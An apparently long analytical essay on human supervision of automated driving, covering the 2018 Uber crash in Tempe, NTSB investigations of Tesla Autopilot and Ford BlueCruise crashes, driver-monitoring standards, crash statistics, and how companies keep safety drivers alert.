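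The Volvo Cars experiments fit the NTSB's view better than Green's, since 72% of the drivers in them avoided the obstacle with about three seconds' warning. The proportion in Tempe could well have been lower, because a person walking in from the side at night is harder to notice than an object straight ahead in the lane. But Green's conclusion that Vasquez's gaze made no difference holds only if a driver watching the road would have failed even to brake in the last second or so, which is much harder to believe.

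### How Uber had set up the job

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, according to the NTSB. Green points out that the crash happened on the 73rd lap, so she had driven 72 uneventful ones. At 11.2 miles a lap, that is about 800 miles. Uber's whole fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if every run was a full lap. The NTSB doesn't report how many dangerous failures safety drivers caught on those runs, so a catch rate can't be calculated from its report. But Vasquez must have concluded from her own laps that the car could manage this road.

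The hazard was nevertheless foreseeable. Vasquez and other safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing the road outside crosswalks. Uber trained its drivers for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, but its software did not include jaywalking among a pedestrian's possible goals. Relying on a human to cover a known gap in the software can be reasonable during development, but the company then has to make sure that the human is watching. Uber had weakened most of the safeguards that might have kept its drivers attentive.

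When Vasquez started training, each test car carried two people, a driver and a colleague in the passenger seat who recorded events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. A new tablet had made recording simpler, and the change allowed Uber to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed someone who might have spotted a hazard and who reminded the driver of the task. It also gave the driver an occasional reason to look away from the road. There is no way to know whether a colleague busy with a laptop would have seen Herzberg in time. The colleague probably mattered more as a deterrent, since few people would stream television for 39 minutes beside a co-worker who could report them.

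Uber also had cameras pointing at its drivers but seldom looked at the recordings. It told investigators that managers made random spot checks, but that checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. It could not document how often managers checked. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 managers identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Company policy classed this as a critical infraction, punishable by dismissal. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine.

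Since managers mostly checked the video after a report, 18 is a minimum. The system also relied on drivers to report themselves or one another, but from the autumn of 2017 each driver was alone in the car. Nobody ever reported Vasquez, and investigators found no evidence that Uber had looked at any video of her before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and in the last quarter of 2017 she received an award for overall performance. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and apparently did not require anyone to check whether the driver watched the road.

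The last safeguard was automatic. The Volvo came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's ADS was in control. Uber and Volvo regarded the Volvo systems and the ADS as incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects, because it limited how hard the car could brake and did nothing to make a crash less severe if it could not prevent it.

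Volvo simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, in 20 variants that covered uncertainty about Herzberg's speed and direction. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the projected impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car missed her in 17 variants, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

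Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The company also rated the system for pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly slower than the car was going. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. Of all the safeguards that Uber had removed or neglected, Volvo's emergency braking was the most likely to have saved Herzberg, since it did not depend on what Vasquez was doing. By December 2018 Uber had also resolved the technical conflict between the two systems. It had changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, and left Volvo's emergency braking on during tests.

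Nobody at Uber's self-driving division had the sole job of assessing the combined effect of these decisions. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also covered that role.

### The probable cause and the objection to it

The NTSB found that the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired (tests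 found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood) and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of self-driving car testing.

But the same report reviews research on whether people can monitor automation for failures and concludes that "humans are very poor at this task". It describes Vasquez's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Green finds it astonishing that the NTSB accepted all this and still named her as the cause. He argues that if almost anyone's attention would fail in that seat, the cause lies with whoever designed the job. He adds that Uber had far more time, knowledge and money to prevent the crash than Vasquez did.

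He suspects that "probable cause" is a technical term for the last event before an accident, and that anything earlier counts as a contributing factor. Even by that definition, he finds the NTSB inconsistent. Herzberg stepped into the car's path at the very end, yet the NTSB lists her crossing only as a contributing factor. The software also failed in the final seconds, but the statement of cause does not mention that failure. He adds that "complacency" explains little, because it makes something Uber's test programme produced sound like a flaw in Vasquez's character.

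Green names Herzberg's decision to cross and Uber's failure to guard against complacency as the two main causes of the crash. But he also holds that most drivers of ordinary cars, who have no such complacency because they are not supervising a machine, would have hit her too. If that were right, the complacency and Uber's failure to prevent it would have made little difference. The case against Uber is stronger if the NTSB is right that an attentive driver would probably have avoided hitting her.

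The best reply to Green is that the research concerns people who try to watch but whose attention slips, or who see a hazard and trust the machine to deal with it. It does not show that people cannot help streaming television. Vasquez put the phone in place before the drive began, when her attention could not yet have worn down, and she knew about the rule against it. The NTSB calls the 26.5-second look "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Many people in her position would have missed some hazards, but that does not mean they would have spent a third of the trip looking down. On this view, her conduct was a cause in its own right, and omitting it from the finding would have been odd.

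This reply explains what Vasquez did, but it is a much weaker defense of Uber, because deliberate conduct can be as predictable as a lapse of attention. In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed her behavior to having made the same trip 73 times successfully. After that many uneventful laps, breaking the rule would have felt safe. Similarly, some drivers on Volvo's test track who received no reminders took long looks away from the road within half an hour.

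Uber could have predicted that some of its drivers would stop watching, because it had already caught 18 of them doing so, but it could not have predicted that Vasquez would, because it had not checked. With a different driver that night, Herzberg might well have lived. But Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe, and if it had kept supervising them the same way, another would probably have been looking at a phone when a car made a serious mistake. By that standard, the backup in Uber's cars was nominal, even though a driver who was watching could have prevented this crash.

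The investigators seem to have reached much the same practical conclusion. Their finding of probable cause focused on Vasquez, but they addressed all six recommendations to organisations: Uber, the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona and an association of state motor vehicle officials.

### Who answered for it

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how press coverage turned to the safety driver, Vasquez, soon after the release of videos from the car, one of which showed Vasquez looking down and then gasping. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. The police later called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019).

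Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in a letter dated 4 March 2019 that her office had reviewed all the evidence presented to it and found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. She sent the question of Vasquez's conduct back to the police for further investigation. According to Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year's self-driving car death*, she also doubted that the video of the collision showed the scene accurately.

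Without Polk's reasons, we cannot tell whether she thought Uber had done little wrong or thought its failings were not crimes. She decided eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the unwatched videos and the 18 drivers.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. Street safety advocates objected that the charge left out her employer and the others who had helped create the danger (Streetsblog USA, *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death*, 2020). On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). The conviction was for an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles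 Levels*). Because she pleaded guilty, no jury considered her account of using Slack or whether an attentive driver could have stopped.

Elish uses the case to illustrate what she calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure despite having had only limited control over the machine. This protects the reputation of the technology.

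Her older examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The control room at Three Mile Island had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, so the operators wrongly inferred it from the level in another tank. The Air France pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after ice blocked the speed sensors, and their controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. In both cases, early coverage focused more on human error than on the design that had encouraged it.

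Elish says this is more than scapegoating, because the system's structure directs the blame. The designers give a person formal responsibility but leave most of the control with the machine, so when something goes wrong, the person looks like the obvious faulty part. The operator isn't always blamed. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the press took up the story, months of inquiry had already identified the cause.

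Vasquez fits the concept less neatly than the Air France pilots do. She had a working brake pedal, a clear view of the road and probably enough time, and she was not dealing with a confusing emergency when the car hit Herzberg. Her case doesn't qualify if a moral crumple zone requires that the operator could have done little. But Elish published her paper before the charge and the NTSB's final report, and what came out later strengthens a different part of her argument. Uber, not Vasquez, decided how many people sat in the car, whether anyone reviewed the video, whether Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and what the software did in the last 1.2 seconds.

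The concept also describes the prosecution much better than the investigation. The NTSB did not treat the technology as faultless, and most of its analysis concerns Uber. The crash did have consequences for the company. It reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test eight days after the crash, and in May 2018 Uber closed its Tempe operation and laid Vasquez off.

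## NTSB investigations of Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise

Uber trained its safety drivers and pointed a camera at each of them, though managers seldom looked at the recordings. Nobody trains ordinary car owners to supervise a machine or reviews how well they do it, so the car has to do whatever checking takes place.

Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are both Level 2 systems, so the driver must watch the road at all times. The NTSB investigated the six crashes in the table, which killed six people. In every crash, the driver failed to respond in time. The fourth column gives a rough upper limit on how much time an attentive driver would have had.

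| Crash | What the system got wrong | What the driver was doing | Time available | How the car checked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Missed a truck crossing the road | Unknown; hands mostly off the wheel | 10 seconds | Steering-wheel sensor |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | Missed a parked fire engine | Hands off the wheel | 3 to 4 seconds | Steering-wheel sensor |
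| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Steered out of its lane towards a barrier | Probably playing a phone game | 6 seconds | Steering-wheel sensor |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Missed a truck crossing the road | Unknown; hands off the wheel | Enough to react, according to the NTSB | Steering-wheel sensor |
| San Antonio, Texas, February 2024 | Missed a stopped car | Looking at the navigation screen | 12 seconds | Camera |
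| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, March 2024 | Missed two stopped cars | Drunk and probably looking at a phone | 5 seconds, perhaps much less | Camera |

### Hands on the wheel

Near Williston, a Tesla travelling at 74 mph drove under a semitrailer that was turning across the highway. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) explains that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic. The automatic emergency braking also failed to activate. The road was straight and the weather was not a problem, so the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla's driver did nothing to avoid the crash, and investigators could not establish why.

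Autopilot gauged the driver's attention by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel, and the weight of a hand was enough to register. If the sensor detected no torque for long enough, the car displayed a message telling the driver to hold the wheel. If he still did not respond, the car chimed, then chimed more loudly, and eventually slowed to a stop in its lane. Above 45 mph, the first message appeared after one to five minutes without torque, depending on conditions. At lower speeds, it appeared only on certain curves.

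The driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes on that trip. The sensor detected his hands on seven occasions, for a total of 25 seconds. He got the message seven times and the first chime six times, but never the second chime, so he must have touched the wheel soon enough each time to prevent it. Once, he went nearly six minutes between alerts without touching the wheel.

The NTSB called wheel torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement, because driving is mainly visual and a person can hold a wheel without looking at the road. The timing of the warnings was just as serious a weakness. After the crash, Tesla cut the wait before a warning to two minutes at highway speeds on suitable roads when no vehicle was ahead, and locked drivers out of automatic steering for up to an hour after repeated warnings. In two minutes, a car at 74 mph covers about two and a half miles. The truck was in view for ten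 seconds, so a check every two minutes could have alerted the driver to it only by luck. Such reminders may build better habits, but they can't be relied on to catch a particular lapse in attention.

In September 2017 the NTSB asked six manufacturers (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to find more effective ways to sense whether drivers were engaged, and to alert those who were not (recommendation H-17-42). Over the next 18 months, three more Teslas that relied on wheel torque to sense engagement crashed (see table).

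In Culver City, a Tesla was following another vehicle on a freeway when that vehicle changed lanes and revealed a parked fire engine. With no moving vehicle ahead, the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. The car's sensor had not detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel for almost four minutes before the crash.

In Mountain View, Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp, where it hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver, who was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. It lists Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The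 driver might have been less severely injured if the crash cushion in front of the barrier had not already been damaged.

NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* covers the Delray Beach crash, which was much like the one in Williston. But this driver had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before impact, and the sensor detected no hands on the wheel for roughly the last eight seconds. A warning system that waits minutes could not have helped him. Autopilot also had not been on long enough for the boredom of monitoring it to explain his inattention. He may have switched it on in order to do something else.

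### Eyes on the road

A camera pointed at the driver's face comes closer to measuring attention. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, the camera sits on top of the steering column and follows the driver's head and eyes. Software assigns each gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument panel, the central screen or the footwell, and counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windshield. After five continuous seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a warning. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds more insistent sounds and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or a stop.

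Because the camera does this checking, drivers can use BlueCruise hands-free on mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps. Ford's software restricts it to those highways, whereas the Tesla driver in Williston could use Autopilot on roads that the owner's manual advised against.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how the camera performed in two crashes eight days apart. In San Antonio, a Mach-E going 75 mph at night hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

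Any look at the windshield, even one of 0.2 seconds, restarted the five-second warning timer. Taken literally, this rule allows a driver to look at the road less than 4% of the time without ever getting a warning. The NTSB cites dashboard-camera experiments by Kosovicheva and her co-authors as evidence that such brief looks are unreliable when hazards are rare.

The camera did detect two of this driver's longer lapses, triggering warnings 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. At the second warning, the car was nearly 900 feet from the Honda, on a straight, lit road with a clear view of 1,300 feet. The driver apparently looked up, since the warnings did not escalate, but within about three seconds he was glancing back and forth at the screen again. The warning came in time, but he still did not notice the stopped car, or did not recognise it as stopped.

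An attentive driver would probably have done better. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, saw the Honda and changed lanes. But she told investigators that she had barely missed it, so it was not easy to avoid. Drivers do not expect a stopped car on a quiet highway, and from a distance it looks much like a moving one.

Ford's engineers knew that the car might not stop for a stationary vehicle. They had designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. At that speed the sensors could mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car and brake in front of other traffic. Ford also told the NTSB that it did not expect current automatic emergency braking, which is a separate system, to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. BlueCruise nevertheless allowed hands-free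 driving at up to 80 mph. The owner's manual warned about the system's limits but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off. Ford was relying on drivers to cover a known gap, as Uber had with jaywalkers, but Uber's safety drivers had practised for that situation and Ford's customers had not.

The Philadelphia crash exposed another weakness of the camera. At 3:16 a.m. a Mach-E hit a car that had stopped behind a disabled one, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. The camera recorded the Ford driver as looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows what appears to be a phone in her hand, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another person sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held there. The software consistently classified him as looking at the road, because the camera could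 not detect what was between his eyes and the windshield.

Her blood alcohol was probably about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and Ford had designed the camera to detect distraction, not drunkenness. She was also driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. BlueCruise permitted this because Ford did not require drivers to use the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. At her speed, the stopped cars would have been in view for about five seconds, but another car swerved around them just before the crash and may have hidden them for much of that time. The NTSB concludes that she had adequate opportunity to respond. That conclusion is more convincing for a sober driver obeying the speed limit, who would have had up to eight seconds. The San Antonio crash is better evidence of how well people supervise a machine, because a drunk driver might well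 have hit the same cars without any automation.

Even a perfect eye tracker might not detect a driver who is thinking about something else, or one who sees an obstacle and waits for the car to react, as some of the Volvo employees did.

### From recommendation H-17-42 to the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, is the main body that can require such changes rather than recommend them. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) records its first Autopilot investigation, which covered 43,781 Teslas and lasted less than seven months. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2017. It found no defect in Tesla's crash avoidance systems, partly because no manufacturer it had asked designed its automatic braking for crossing traffic at the time.

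NHTSA opened a second, much broader investigation in August 2021, after a series of Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency found 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It updated their software to make warnings more prominent, add checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

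In April 2024 NHTSA closed that investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. It had learned of 20 crashes in updated cars, and it was concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse some of it. Even a good remedy would leave some crashes, so these 20 do not prove that the update failed. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after it, on similar roads.

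By its 2026 report, the NTSB had rated the response to H-17-42 as acceptable for five of the six manufacturers and unacceptable for one. The report does not name the one rated unacceptable, but in early 2020 Tesla was the only manufacturer that had not replied. In 2020 the NTSB also asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring. SAE never responded. NHTSA did research but issued no standard, and in 2026 the NTSB replaced those requests with a more specific one, that NHTSA require systems that add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and warn drivers sooner.

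Europe already has tests for most of this. Euro NCAP, a programme that rates the safety of new cars, requires a warning after three seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds within any 30. The count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds, so the San Antonio driver's 0.4-second glances would not have reset it. To earn top ratings, cars must also detect phones held near the top of the wheel. EU law has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

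The NTSB was less critical of Ford than of Tesla in assigning causes. It named weak monitoring as a contributing factor in the Tesla crash in Mountain View, and in Williston it blamed a design that allowed the driver to disengage for long periods. It named no such factor in either BlueCruise crash, although its report on them concludes that Ford's monitoring "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction". Ford's spokesperson, quoted by KTVZ, stressed that investigators found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is not reassuring, because it suggests that the car was working as Ford designed it when it did not respond to the Honda and accepted the driver's glances.

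The driver in Philadelphia is charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still awaiting a trial date in March 2026, according to Newsday. NHTSA's defects office has opened its own investigation of BlueCruise, WardsAuto reports. In September 2026 the office also began investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11, according to Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026).

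From September 2029, a federal rule will require nearly all new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, by day or night, without the driver's help. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must at least activate automatically. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it braked as early as a car that just manages to stop from 62 mph. That would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

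### Whether monitoring changes behaviour

Studies in ordinary traffic have found that drivers using Level 2 systems handle phones and screens more, and look away from the road for longer at a time, than when they drive manually. The NTSB cites evidence on whether better systems are harder to supervise. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a later system that could steer for longer without interruption than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer.

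Drivers do respond to reminders. Mueller and colleagues (2025), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, followed drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel. The drivers received a first reminder every 3.2 miles on average. As they got used to the system, they responded sooner and fewer reminders escalated. But the Institute's president, David Harkey, cautioned that this did not necessarily mean they were more attentive. They could simply have been learning how much they had to do to satisfy the system, much as the driver in Williston seems to have done.

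The share of owners comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving also varied by manufacturer, from 12% to 52% in a survey by the same institute. That is a wide range for systems that all require constant supervision. The more comfortable owners reported doing more things besides driving, though a survey cannot show whether the comfort or the behavior came first.

Another approach is to give the driver more to do, by letting the driver steer along with the system and having the system centre the car less precisely in the lane. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that this made drivers more engaged, apparently because they could feel that the steering was imperfect. It works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and manufacturers are mostly moving toward hands-free driving. According to Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*, Ford's next BlueCruise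 will handle merges and interchanges from on-ramp to off-ramp while the driver supervises. If Reagan's result applies to it, owners will supervise it less closely than they do the present version.

### Whether supervised cars crash less

Manufacturers can reply that investigators see only the failures, and that a supervised machine may still be safer than a person driving alone. To support this argument, Tesla reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot in use in the third quarter of 2024, compared with one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it and a national average of one per 670,000 miles.

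The national average is a poor benchmark for Tesla's crash figures because it includes older cars and counts police-reported crashes, most of which do not set off an airbag. Tesla counts only crashes severe enough to trigger an airbag or another restraint. Comparing Teslas with Teslas is fairer, but people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are much rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any car crashes once per 4 million miles on highways and once per 800,000 miles elsewhere, whether or not automation is on. If 95% of automated miles and 30% of manual miles are on highways, cars will crash once per 3.3 million miles with automation and once per 1.05 million without it. Automation would look three times safer even though it prevented no crashes. Autopilot may still have a benefit, but Tesla's figures cannot establish one unless they separate the types of road.

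Drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. At the average US death rate, a little over 1.2 per 100 million miles, that distance would involve about 12 deaths, and perhaps half as many on the highways where hands-free driving is allowed. The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes killed three people, fewer than either estimate, but nobody knows whether three is the full count. Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the second a month later from the NTSB.

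The official crash data have the same problem. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 and Ford 35. Tesla accounted for about 85% of all reports, but the NTSB suspects this is mainly because its cars automatically notify the company of crashes. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Without complete counts or the number of miles driven with each system, these reports cannot show which system is safer, or whether any is safer than manual driving.

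Which crashes to count can also be unclear. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). This overrode the company's Full Self-Driving system, Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports. A manufacturer could fairly exclude such a crash from a measure of its software, but a comparison of a person and a machine together with a person alone has to include the harm the person does by intervening.

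A better test compares similar cars with and without the system. Jessica Cicchino (2024), also of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, did this with Nissans from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. All had crash avoidance features, such as collision warnings, and some also had partial automation. After she adjusted for other differences, such as headlight quality, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. By contrast, good evidence shows that automatic emergency braking prevents crashes.

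Her result does not settle the question for current systems, because the cars were old and did not offer hands-free driving. She also compared cars that had the feature with cars that did not, rather than miles driven with it on and off. If owners seldom used it, even a large benefit or harm would hardly show. Drivers paying less attention could also have cancelled out a real benefit, such as steadier steering. Still, the manufacturers are the ones claiming an improvement, and they hold the mileage records needed to demonstrate it.

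## How companies keep safety drivers alert, and whether it works

A company that tests self-driving cars can interview its safety drivers before they supervise a car, limit their hours and dismiss them for looking at a phone, which a carmaker cannot do with its customers. Uber made little use of these powers before the Tempe crash and redesigned the job afterwards.

### Uber's new rules

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on 20 December 2018. According to the NTSB, each car again carried two people. The one in the driver's seat only watched the road and took over in emergencies, while the one in the passenger seat logged events and acted as a second monitor. Uber also limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Before the crash, it had allowed ten hours of driving and required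 a break only after four and a half.

A new camera system tracked the driver's attention. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video and decided whether to act.

How much the chime would have helped in Tempe depends on how long "several seconds" is. Vasquez's last look down began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. A chime after three seconds would have left her about three seconds to look up, see Herzberg and brake, and a chime after five would have been too late. The report to the supervisor was probably more valuable than the chime, because a supervisor would have found out if Vasquez had looked away for that long on earlier shifts.

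Other changes did not depend on the driver's attention. Uber left Volvo's automatic braking on and removed the one-second delay that had guarded against violent braking for false alarms. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres have injured test drivers at the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox, some of whom needed months off work. Uber told the NTSB that it had seen no increase in false alarms since removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

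The lower speed may have improved safety as much as all the new supervision. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs about 72 feet to stop from 44 mph needs about 23 feet from 25 mph. But a one-mile loop is even more repetitive than the 11-mile loop in Tempe.

The NTSB concluded that adding a second person and live monitoring "begins to address" Uber's failures of oversight. The caution is justified, because the new rules show only what Uber asked of its drivers. Only measuring how often they caught the system's mistakes could show how well they did it.

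### What the industry's standards ask for

In November 2019, the same month the NTSB adopted its Tempe report, an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) published a voluntary best practice for test drivers. AVSC (2019) recommends a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads and the maturity of the system. It bans personal phones for the driver, and for a co-driver while the system is driving. It also says companies should monitor drivers' attention, either with live warnings or by periodically reviewing recordings, and hire people who like new technology but expect it to fail.

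Little research supports the two-hour figure. AVSC acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers, and points instead to the legal limits for pilots, truck drivers and train crews. But unlike truck drivers, safety drivers spend most of their shift not steering. Mackworth's observers began missing more signals within half an hour. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), a test-track study of fatigue in automated cars, cites earlier work that found sleepiness, mind-wandering and impaired vigilance after as little as 15 minutes. Its own drives lasted 50 minutes, twice as long as those in related studies, so experiments of this kind offer little evidence about a driver's second hour. A break every two hours probably limits exhaustion, but it comes too late to prevent the early drop in vigilance.

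SAE International then used material from the consortium's document in its own guidance, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), usually called J3018. J3018 covers only test drivers who sit in the car, because too little was known about remote ones. It also gives no guidance on collecting data about how well test drivers perform, noting that this raises legal and risk management questions, so a company can follow J3018 without learning its catch rate.

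Outside checks have focused on procedures and skills. In December 2021 the AVSC announced that the certification body TÜV SÜD had audited how Argo AI, a self-driving car developer, selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. In July 2026 SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) introduced a certificate for test drivers, with an examination. Examiners can establish that a person takes over competently when they expect to, but not that the same person will be watching the road late in a quiet night shift.

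### Waymo's defences against fatigue

In 2012 and 2013 Waymo, then Google's self-driving car project, let Google employees who had not worked on its system use it on freeways after two hours of training. The employees knew that the system was experimental and that cameras were filming them. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) reports that some fell asleep at the wheel for extended periods, and others made extensive use of their phones and other devices. Incautious behaviour occurred in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and 66% of those longer than 30. By the end of the programme, every participant had clearly been inattentive at times. The company cites this trial as one reason it stopped pursuing systems that rely on a driver.

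Waymo still needs safety drivers for testing, and its 2022 fatigue framework sets out 20 countermeasures for keeping them awake. Drivers rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale when they start or resume supervising. If they report a six or worse, they and their supervisor should consider a break. Favaro and colleagues advise against using these ratings to judge performance, since drivers would then have a reason to claim they were alert.

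A camera also tracks the driver's eyes and head. When it detects drowsiness or distraction, it can alert the driver with a tone, a vibrating seat and a flashing light, then send live video to several remote raters, who independently rate the driver's drowsiness. The raters also check other drivers periodically, and they cannot tell a routine clip from a flagged one, so the alarm does not bias them. In serious cases, the company sends someone to retrieve the car and its driver. Staying vigilant is hard for the raters too, because they spend most of their time watching people who are wide awake, so the camera's continuous monitoring is important.

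Most of the framework targets fatigue, which Favaro and colleagues distinguish from deliberate distraction such as Vasquez's. They describe methods but do not report a trial of them, so their paper does not establish how many more failures drivers catch when they are alert.

### Whether a second person helps

Uber and the NTSB both treated the second person as an important safeguard. The AVSC recommends at least two people during early testing, and SAE International does so partly because they can keep each other attentive, according to GardnerWeb's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. In principle, a second person could greatly reduce the number of missed failures. If two people each missed 20% of failures independently, only 4% would get past both.

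Waymo's experience suggests that the driver and the second person do not miss things independently. Favaro and colleagues found that a second person is not enough to guard against fatigue. The passenger sits beside the driver, without a clear view of the driver's face, and may be busy with other work. Drivers took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague and were reluctant to report one they liked. They timed their breaks to suit the other person. Some stopped judging their own alertness because they assumed the colleague would speak up if anything was wrong. The second person gets bored too, especially if watching the driver is their only task.

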